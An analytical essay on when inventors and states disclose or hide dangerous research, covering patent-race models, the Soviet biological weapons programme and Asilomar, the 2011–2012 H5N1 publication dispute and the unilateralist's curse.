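Suppose the prize is only $50 million and costs are still $10 million a year. Once the rival learns it is behind, it expects to win $12.5 million and spend $15 million, so it quits. The leader is then certain to win, though it needs two years on average to finish alone. Its expected profit is $30 million, compared with $22.5 million if it had kept quiet and the rival had stayed. The technology arrives half a year later than under secrecy, and a full year later than if the leader had shared the method.

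In this example, transparency about progress slows the technology, while sharing the method speeds it up. But a firm can struggle to show its progress without giving away some of the method. Even a firm that has not finished step one would like its rival to quit, so a claim of success without proof is not very convincing. In Anton and Yao's model, the inventor has to prove its strength by disclosing some usable knowledge.

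They suggest that the Ford Motor Company may have done something similar. Between 1913 and 1915 Ford let journalists write in detail about its new moving assembly line, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. Competitors could learn a great deal from this coverage, though not everything they needed to make the system work. They could also see how cheaply Ford was producing cars and how unwise it would be to compete directly. Ford may have had other reasons, such as publicity.

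Patent-race models also assume that the loser gets nothing. In the atomic race, being the second country to build a bomb was still very valuable in 1949, and Stalin kept pursuing one after Hiroshima proved that he was behind.

### Hiding success to keep a rival from responding

A leader may prefer secrecy if news of its progress would help a rival make better choices. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* shows when a firm will hide a first-stage solution from a rival that is still unsure whether a solution exists. In the model, the first firm to disclose earns a reward, but both firms can then work on the second stage.

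A firm that finds the solution early discloses it, because its rival has plenty of time left and may well find the solution too, so waiting risks the reward. A firm that finds the solution later keeps quiet, because its rival is growing pessimistic and may give up if it hears nothing for a little longer.

In the paper's numerical example, each firm starts out 80 percent confident that the first stage is possible. If time is measured in years, a firm that succeeds in the first five weeks or so discloses, one that succeeds in the next ten weeks conceals, and one that has not succeeded by then gives up. Let a be the rate of success in the first stage if it is possible, b the rate in the second, and p₁ and p₂ the rewards for the two stages. The period of concealment then lasts

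ln[a(p₁ + p₂)/(ap₁ − bp₂)]/(a + b).

With the paper's values (a = 1, b = 0.5, p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.2), this is 0.19 years. If the final reward rose to equal the first, and research were cheap enough for firms to stay that long, it would be 0.92 years. If the final reward were twice the first, firms would never disclose.

Secrecy can also make two competing firms less likely to succeed than one working alone. With the high research costs in the example, a firm working alone has a 40 percent chance of solving the first stage. When two firms compete, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 36 percent, because each comes to fear that the other has already succeeded and is hiding it. At a quarter of the cost, two firms do slightly better than one.

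In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a new one that would make development faster. A firm that finds the new technology can hide it, or patent it and license it to its rival. But a patent may not stop a rival that has independently made the same discovery, because the law may give that rival a "prior-use defence".

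A made-up example in the model shows why a firm can gain by hiding a new technology. Suppose firms develop the product at a rate of 0.5 a year with the old technology and 3 a year with the new one, and find the new technology at a rate of 1 a year. Suppose also that the prize is so large that running costs don't matter, and that the prior-use defence always succeeds.

If the discoverer patents, its rival will pay about 36 percent of the prize for a licence. Without one, the rival would switch to the old technology and win with probability 0.5/3.5, or about 14 percent. A licence raises that to 50 percent. The discoverer keeps an even chance of winning and collects the fee, which together are worth about 86 percent of the prize.

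If the discoverer says nothing, the rival keeps looking for a technology the discoverer already has. The discoverer has a 3/4 chance of finishing before the rival finds it. If the rival finds it first, the two are level and each has an even chance of winning, so the discoverer's overall chance is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5 percent. Hiding is slightly better because it keeps the rival on what is now the wrong route.

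This concealment delays the product. It takes eight months on average if the firms share the technology as soon as one of them finds it, and nine and a half if both hide it. In this example, firms hide the technology if the prize is worth more than about 14 years of one firm's running costs. If the prize is worth less, they license the technology, because the running costs saved by finishing sooner outweigh the gain from hiding it. A weaker prior-use defence can make firms share even when the prize is very large. If the defence succeeds no more than 80 percent of the time, a firm that hides its discovery runs too great a risk that its rival will patent it first.

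Kim and Poggi conclude that very high stakes can slow innovation by encouraging secrecy. This may be one of the more useful results for dangerous technologies, since a self-interested inventor will be least willing to share the technologies that give the winner the most power. The size of the effect is less certain, because the model leaves out spying and employees who change jobs.

This is hard to correct with a general rule in favour of disclosure. *Preemption Games with Private Information* shows that stronger patent rights need not make firms disclose more. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that each have private evidence about whether a risky project is worth investing in. In this model, policies that push all the firms to disclose can backfire, especially when competition is severe. Secrecy can even help people who share a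 technology and want to improve it. In *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021), letting members of such a group secretly discard some of their innovations makes them work harder, and under natural conditions leaves them better off than if they had to disclose everything.

### Credit for partial results

Scientists race for credit, as Joliot did in 1939, and they can earn some of it before the final result. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued that scientists would share unfinished work only under something like a social contract, because each would rather read the others' results and keep his own secret. *Is a Bird in the Hand Worth Two in the Bush?* (Thomas Boyer, 2014) and *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Remco Heesen, 2017) showed that self-interest can often be enough to make them share. Both papers model a project as a series of steps and give credit for each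 step to whoever publishes it first.

Suppose each step of the two-step race earns one unit of credit. A scientist who publishes step one gets that unit and has an even chance of earning the next, for an average of 1.5. If she hides it, half the time she finishes step two first and publishes both, earning 2. The other half of the time, her rival finds and publishes step one, leaving her an even chance at step two, worth 0.5. Hiding earns 1.25 on average, so she publishes.

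More generally, let c₁ and c₂ be the credit for the two steps, and let p be her chance of winning a level race. Publishing is better if

c₁ > p × c₂.

When the two scientists are equally fast, sharing step one is worthwhile only if that step earns more than half as much credit as step two. A much faster scientist needs more credit for step one, since she would probably win both steps anyway, but equal credit for the two steps is still enough.

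This result depends on each scientist being equally good at both steps. It can fail when publication helps some competitors much more than others. Suppose each step earns one unit of credit, and the rival is a rich laboratory that is slow to have ideas but quick to exploit them, with a rate of 0.25 on step one and 2 on step two. Our scientist has a rate of 0.5 on both. If she publishes step one, she gets one unit and a 20 percent chance of another, for an expected credit of 1.2. If she hides it, she has a two-thirds chance of finishing step two before the laboratory finishes step one, and her expected credit is 1.4. She would publish only if step one earned more than 1.6 times as much credit as step two.

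Credit can therefore encourage sharing among similar laboratories, but it works less well when one has far more money or machines. Credit also doesn't depend on how dangerous a result is, so a physicist who will gain more credit by publishing has the same incentive whether the result leads to a better microscope or a bomb.

### What disclosure did to later invention

In these models, disclosure generally speeds up later work. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) predicts that people will set new records faster when they can see the best solution, because they can improve it in small steps. When leaders hide their solutions, others have to refine inferior ones or attempt larger leaps. Three groups of economists have used changes in American patent rules and patent access to measure how much disclosure matters in practice.

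*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger, 2021) studied the libraries where Americans could read patents before the internet, many of which opened after 1975. A patent gave its owner the same rights everywhere in the country, so opening a library changed only how easily people nearby could read the documents. Local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent compared with similar regions. The effect disappeared once people could read patents online, which supports the idea that access to information caused it. Some of the increase may have come from people learning how to apply for patents, rather than from new inventions.

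In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied a 1999 law that made the United States publish most patent applications 18 months after filing, rather than when it granted the patent. This brought publication forward by about two years. They compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not affect. After the law, the American patents received more citations, and received them sooner. There were also fewer very similar patents, which suggests that firms duplicated less research. Research spending rose more at firms in fields where patents had previously taken longer to appear, by about 4 percent for each standard deviation of extra delay.

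Daniel Gross (2019), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the reverse policy. During the Second World War the American patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors could not publish their work or apply for patents abroad. Gross compared fields with many orders to fields with few, and found that firms moved their patenting away from the affected fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the secret inventions and later inventions that built on them, but they seem to have kept the technology out of public view.

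All three studies measure follow-on invention, not danger. More citations are good for most technologies, but a secrecy order on a radar circuit in 1943 was meant to stop others from building on it. Gross could estimate how much secrecy hurt American inventors, but he could not observe what German or Japanese engineers would have done with the same patents.

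## 1969 to 1992: open biology and the secret Soviet weapons programme

The American government gave up biological weapons in the early 1970s, and American biologists went on publishing their research openly. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union signed a treaty against the weapons and secretly built a programme to make them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes it as by far the largest programme of its kind.

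### The American renunciation and the treaty

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, including those meant to sicken people rather than kill them. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out his decision, confined American work to defence, such as immunisation, but allowed research into "offensive aspects" where defenders needed to know what they might face. That exception was sensible, but an outsider could hardly tell permitted research from banned research.

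Britain had proposed a treaty that August. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

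The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. In a discussion by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that this wording made the definition of a weapon depend on whether the owner's lawyers could find another excuse for having it. The Lilienthal board had warned in 1946 that inspectors of atomic plants would likewise have to judge an owner's intentions, but this treaty did not provide for inspectors.

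### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was making little progress. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, later claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Soviet biology was also weak because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, which remained banned until 1964.

Leitenberg dates the decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Zilinskas (2016), his co-author on the main history of the subject, places it between 1969 and 1971 in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The government then created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to a new directorate of the General Staff. The country had a real industry making medicines and food supplements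 from microbes, which gave Biopreparat a plausible cover.

Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health had 40 to 50 facilities between them, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were factories kept in reserve. Together, these factories could have begun making thousands of tons of material within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents (germs and toxins used in weapons) and the means of delivering them.

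### What Moscow made of the renunciation

The Soviet government has never released its documents from the time of the decision. Most of the evidence comes from former Biopreparat scientists, who lacked the clearance to know what the leadership discussed.

The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Soviet officials also sounded doubtful in public. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team through former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

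This is good evidence that disbelief was the official line, but weaker evidence that the leaders shared it. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known the Americans had stopped, but may not have told the generals and politicians, since military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons.

The Americans had given the Soviets some reason to doubt the renunciation. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false reports about American chemical and biological research. After the renunciation they used a double agent to claim that a secret biological programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision. He also found no mention of them in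 Communist Party documents from 1986 to 1992, but documents from that period are weak evidence about 1971.

Even without the double agent, the renunciation was hard to verify. Suppose a Soviet analyst thought the Americans were equally likely to have ended their programme or hidden it. An honest government would certainly destroy its old stocks in front of journalists, as the United States did. A dishonest one might do so 70 percent of the time, because it could make new stocks later. After seeing the destruction, the analyst should raise his estimate of American honesty only from 50 to 59 percent. If the Americans had instead opened all their laboratories to repeated inspection, which a dishonest government might risk only 10 percent of the time, his estimate would have risen to 91 percent.

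A Soviet leader who believed that the Americans had given up biological weapons could still have favoured expanding the Soviet programme. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff saw an advantage in weapons that no enemy knew about or could defend against. American restraint would have increased that advantage. No document shows that anyone in Moscow reasoned this way, but if anyone did, better proof of American sincerity might not have prevented the expansion.

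The renunciation also gave an argument to Soviet officers who thought biological weapons were pointless in a nuclear age, since the Americans had apparently reached a similar conclusion. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, had to answer them. Zilinskas thinks he probably claimed that the Americans had simply moved the work to companies and universities. This was almost impossible to disprove, because American universities were openly doing a great deal of new biology.

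### Scientists who wanted laboratories

The best-supported explanation for the expansion is that biologists wanted money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist who rose quickly in both the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. Former weapons scientists almost all said he did the most to persuade the leadership. Several said he had no interest in weapons himself and used them to gain political power and money for the institutes he favoured.

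Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. The story that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 comes from a colleague, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had heard about the memorandum from friends but never read it. Still, a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute has publicly praised him for persuading the leadership, though the director described the work as protecting the country from biological threats.

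Western publications helped people like Ovchinnikov make their case. His colleague Aleksandr Baev recalled being struck by a genetics paper in *Nature* in 1969 and by news that the US Congress had granted $10 million for genetic research. They convinced him that something important was coming and that the Soviet Union would miss it, though neither gave him a method for making a weapon. The French neutron paper had a similar effect on German and British physicists in April 1939.

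Genetic engineering itself can explain only part of the Soviet decision, because the experiments that established it appeared in 1972 and 1973, after the decision was made. The leadership was betting on what the field might become. Zilinskas also says that Smirnov must have seen two alarming articles about American weapons research. One appeared in an American army journal in 1970, and Soviet officers may well have taken it for official policy, because a Soviet journal would not have printed such a thing without approval. But two retired Soviet generals wrote the other in 1977, too late to influence the decision.

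Older American work gave the Soviet programme more direct help. Leitenberg writes that the programme learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on American biological weapons during the war, and from technical reports that the Defense Department carelessly made public. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before the United States ended it in 1969.

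Explanations based on military plans are much more speculative. Many former scientists thought China was the intended target, because the two countries had fought on their border in 1969 and China had far more people. Zilinskas also describes how the weapons might have been used in various kinds of war with the United States. These ideas are plausible, but he drew them largely from guesses by scientists who had never seen the plans.

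### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

While Biopreparat was growing, the inventors of genetic engineering publicly stopped some of their own work because they were worried about accidents. According to Yi (2025), the concern began in 1971 with Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. She had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria, and other biologists feared the bacteria might escape.

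In 1974 a committee led by Berg published its concerns in *Science* and asked for an international meeting. Russo recounts in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that the group also called for an international moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium applied to experiments, but the methods were already in print, so it barely limited what a weapons scientist could read about them.

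The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* calls the moratorium voluntary and widely accepted. In 1939, by contrast, Szilard could not get a handful of laboratories to keep quiet about neutrons. Berg was asking for less, since biologists could keep the credit for what they had already published and had to wait only until the meeting. They also had a reason to comply, because they and their neighbours would be the first to suffer from an accident. But these scientists worked in the open, and nobody could have checked whether a secret military laboratory was complying. In the year of the moratorium, the Soviet government issued a decree to speed up biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

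The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Its purpose was to review the science and discuss how to deal with the hazards, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). The meeting led to the American government's 1976 safety guidelines, under which the work went ahead with precautions to contain the organisms.

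The organisers deliberately kept weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they feared an alarmist reaction and claimed that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. The convention was not yet in force and had no inspectors. Three respected Soviet scientists attended the meeting.

There was also a professional reason to keep weapons off the agenda. Treating the danger as a technical question of containment helped to justify leaving the rules to scientists, whereas a discussion of weapons would have brought in diplomats and generals. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes that some participants wanted an explicit ban on developing biological weapons. The narrow agenda probably made it easier to agree on laboratory safety, but it meant the meeting did nothing to address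 deliberate misuse. Even a strong statement would have had little effect on the Soviet government, which was about to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Why so much money produced so little

By 1990 the Soviet Union had spent nearly two decades trying to improve its weapons with genetic engineering, yet Leitenberg found that its stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames organisation more than science. She argues that a weapons programme's success depends not only on information and trained people but also on how managers divide the work and whether scientists can learn from each other.

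MacKenzie and Spinardi had made a similar point about the judgement of nuclear weapons designers. Biology adds a further difficulty because living things change and respond to small differences in handling. Discussing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, Eden and colleagues describe long delays and repeated failures when the American and Soviet programmes moved work from one site to another. The original team's tacit knowledge did not move with the written procedures.

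The Soviet system made this kind of learning difficult. The government put facilities far apart and restricted what scientists could tell each other. The KGB and the party interfered in research, and some scientists faked results. When a good director made progress, the other institutes often could not benefit from it. American scientists had less to fear, but their programme was low priority, poorly coordinated and frequently reorganised. After almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces.

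Hymans asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if it was so badly run. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that political representatives watched every facility, and that a few capable directors and patrons had worked around the system.

Hymans's other objection is harder to dismiss. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, and he thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the leak was an accident with an unfinished product, and that a weapon also needs a reliable means of delivery. That is a reasonable standard for judging a military programme, but a programme that fails it can still be extremely dangerous.

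Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist in the discussion, pointed out that such a badly organised programme is a poor test of what genetic engineering can do for weapons. The Soviet record is therefore good evidence that money and published papers were not enough in the 1970s and 1980s, but much weaker evidence about what a well-run laboratory could do with later tools.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the convention may have made the programme less productive, even without inspectors, by forcing it to hide. The size of this effect is uncertain because the Soviet Union kept all its military research in closed compartments, including legal work. But Zilinskas notes that biological weapons had an even higher classification than nuclear ones because they were about to become illegal, so the treaty probably added to the secrecy.

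### Secrecy and the missing response

Pasechnik, by then the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The Sverdlovsk leak had already made Western governments suspicious, but they had no right to inspect the site and could not confirm or rule out their suspicions.

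Britain and the United States protested together in March 1990, and their leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation, under American pressure, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says he officially acknowledged the programme and ordered it dismantled in April 1992. Russia agreed that September to let foreigners visit its military biological laboratories, but it never carried out the agreement, and under Vladimir Putin it went back to denying that the offensive programme had existed.

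An invented example shows how the lack of inspection affected the Soviet choice. Suppose a secret programme gives a government a military advantage worth 10 units and costs 2 to run, and that exposure would cost another 20 in lost trade and credit. If d is the probability of exposure, cheating pays as long as

10 − 2 > 20d,

or whenever d is below 40 percent. Without inspectors, Soviet leaders had little reason to expect a risk that high. Inspectors might not have raised it enough by themselves, since Biopreparat could show them real civilian work and the army could keep them out of its own laboratories. The penalty matters as well. If exposure costs only 5 units, cheating pays even when discovery is certain, and the diplomatic protests of 1990 did not cost Gorbachev very much.

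If Western governments had known about the Soviet programme in the 1970s, they would have had more to bargain with. According to a quotation that Zilinskas repeats, Leonid Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed capitalist credits, agriculture and technology for a while. Western governments could have made these conditional on inspections. They might also have restarted their own weapons programmes, so Soviet secrecy may have prevented a race as well as a diplomatic response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, timely news of cheating can sustain restraint. The Americans had no such timely news, and they kept their side of the bargain for about eighteen years before a defector told them how large the Soviet programme was.

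## 2001 to 2026: decisions to publish or withhold dangerous biology

While Russia kept its military laboratories closed to outsiders, biologists elsewhere were openly producing results that a weapons programme would have hidden. They often noticed the danger only after finishing a paper. They, their journals and sometimes their governments then had to decide how much of it to publish.

### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza

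In 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made a much deadlier form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. They had been trying to make mice infertile, because mice are a serious pest in Australia. The new virus killed even some vaccinated mice, which raised the worry that someone would try to change smallpox in the same way. The researchers consulted Australian officials and decided to publish, partly to warn other scientists that this could happen.

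A year later another team announced that it had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. After these two papers, a group of journals agreed to screen manuscripts for material that was especially easy to misuse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The agreement was not legally binding.

In October 2005 American scientists published the last part of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people, and described a virus they had rebuilt from it. The United States had recently set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board reviewed the papers shortly before they appeared and unanimously supported publication, because the findings could help others design vaccines and drugs. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy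 protested in the *New York Times* that the genome was in effect a weapon design. However, descendants of the 1918 virus had circulated for decades, so most people had some immunity to it.

### The bird flu papers

People had no such protection against H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects humans but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects.

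The board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, as NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* announced on 20 December 2011. The request was not binding, and the government promised to find a secure way to give the details to people who needed them for public health. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous." The board also worried about accidents. It feared that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

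A member of Fouchier's team said that the group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that both journals accepted redaction in principle, on condition that the government set up its system for sharing the omitted details. The government did not set up the system in time. One obstacle was that American and Dutch rules restricted the export of sensitive information, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

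The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different objection. On 30 December it warned that the research could undermine an agreement it had reached that year, under which countries share samples of flu viruses and in return get a share of the benefits, such as vaccines (statement listed in National Academies, *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. If rich countries now kept the most important findings to themselves, the countries where the virus was spreading would have less reason to send samples.

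A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The American board, NSABB, met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers, and heard new, unpublished evidence about the virus in nature. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

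| Issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Neither paper seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Fouchier's seemed to describe exactly that, and someone could soon misuse it |
| Surveillance | Knowing the mutations could help people spot dangerous strains in birds, pigs and humans | Natural viruses might evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract from others |
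| Defence | The data could guide vaccine stockpiles, and secrecy would damage cooperation between countries | Cooperation was essential, but most of the benefit would not come soon |

The main disagreement was over what Fouchier had made. He reported in his published paper that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it. This supports the majority's view, although ferrets are an imperfect guide to how a virus affects people. The majority said it would have to reconsider if the paper contained enough information to build a virus that was both lethal and airborne.

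Some virologists thought the board should never have asked for cuts. Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, reports the virologist Vincent Racaniello's argument that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who become interested in a problem. A list of approved readers would probably leave these people out. This is a drawback of restricted access, but it applies to any dangerous result, so it doesn't help a board decide which results to release.

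The director of NIH and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May, and Fouchier's followed in June, after the Dutch government gave him an export licence.

The dispute also led to two pauses in the experiments themselves. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the moratorium lasted a year. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the United States stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such projects case by case. Both papers were published during the first pause, and neither pause restricted access to them.

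### What has happened since 2012

Laboratories now check new H5N1 sequences for mutations like those in the two papers, as the majority had hoped, but this helps only if someone is already collecting samples from the right animals. The minority had warned that surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous virus before it spread. H5N1 had probably been circulating in American dairy cattle for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024. It spread largely through infected udders and milk, which the ferret experiments had given nobody a reason to monitor.

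Nobody has publicly traced an attack or an accident to the papers in the 14 years since 2012. This is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't rule out a small risk. If publication had created a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, the chance of getting through 14 years without one would still be 0.99¹⁴, or 87 percent. With a 20 percent annual risk, it would be only 4 percent. For a disease that could kill millions of people, even a 1 percent annual risk would have been far too high.

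### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot's group had selfish reasons to publish in 1939, including credit and money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that dangerous results would get out too often even if every laboratory cared only about the common good. Suppose that several laboratories have the same result, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory judges this for itself. If each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N laboratories publishes is

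P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five laboratories decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly choosing to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With 20 laboratories it is 88 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. In one of their examples, four governments probably knew how the hydrogen bomb worked by the late 1970s, and each had kept quiet. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear policy.

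The 41 percent figure depends on laboratories making mistakes independently. Those that read the same papers and consult the same advisers tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors always coincided, the risk would stay at 10 percent however many laboratories there were. On the other hand, scientists also want credit, which makes each more likely to publish than in the model.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this:

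- The laboratories can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may not settle the disagreement, and it is awkward when the evidence is itself the dangerous information.
- Each laboratory can demand a larger expected benefit before it acts, on the assumption that it is probably the most optimistic of the group. In one of their examples, where the true value of an action and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1, two actors should require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54, and four should require 1.
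- The laboratories can let someone else decide, for example by following an existing law or taking a majority vote.

Voting is very effective in the simple case, because three of the five laboratories would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is 0.9 percent. The American board voted on the H5N1 papers, but it represented one country, and the Dutch government still had to make its own decision. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, national rules can shift the problem from laboratories to countries, so that the most permissive country decides.

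The same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can block something useful. If five officials must all approve a system for sharing data, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will block it. This may be closer to what happened in 2012, when everyone on the board agreed that a secure way to share the details was badly needed, but nobody could provide one.

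Critics accept the mathematics but doubt how often it matters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already correct many individual mistakes. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials will test it. But he makes an exception for experiments like those on H5N1 flu, because ordinary scientific review did not develop to handle small chances of enormous disasters. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, goes further. It argues that a general principle of conformity slows progress, and that opponents of an action should identify a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries.

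Delaying publication can also lead to deaths. Suppose a paper would save 1,000 lives a year through better vaccines, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster that kills 10 million people unless a defence is ready first. The expected loss from the disaster is 1,000 lives, so it is worth waiting for the defence only if it will take less than a year. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, it is worth waiting up to ten years. Nobody in 2012 could have said which probability was closer to the truth for H5N1, which is a large part of why experts who agreed about the biology could still disagree about publication.

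### Botulinum, gene drives and mirror life

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin from a sick infant. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it. After consulting federal agencies, they published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until there was a treatment. Other scientists later released the sequence, and by 2015 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

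This secrecy was sensible because it had a purpose and a condition for ending it. But other laboratories needed the sequence or the bacterium to check whether the toxin was untreatable, so withholding them from everyone probably prolonged the uncertainty that justified the secrecy. Giving a trusted laboratory early access might have settled the question sooner.

Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues at Harvard made the opposite choice in July 2014, publicly describing a new approach to gene drives before building it so that regulators and the public could discuss safeguards. A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of about half, so the alteration can spread through a wild population. It might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also damage an ecosystem.

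Early in 2015 two biologists in San Diego, who had apparently come up with the idea independently, reported a working gene drive in fruit flies. That summer scientists from both groups joined others in recommending precautions for laboratories. If the Harvard group had kept quiet, the San Diego result would probably still have come out, but with less preparation. It also helped that a gene drive needs many generations to spread, which gives people far more time to notice it and respond than a contagious human virus would.

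The warning about mirror life came at an even earlier stage of research, before anyone had made such an organism. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Some biologists hoped to build bacteria from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards this goal, warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to make the bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

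"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so its warning gave a would-be attacker very little to use. The warning mainly affected incentives, and restraint was easier to accept because few careers or companies yet depended on mirror bacteria and a government would gain little from a weapon that might infect its own people and crops. Szilard had asked for restraint when fission already promised both energy and bombs, which made his request much harder to accept.

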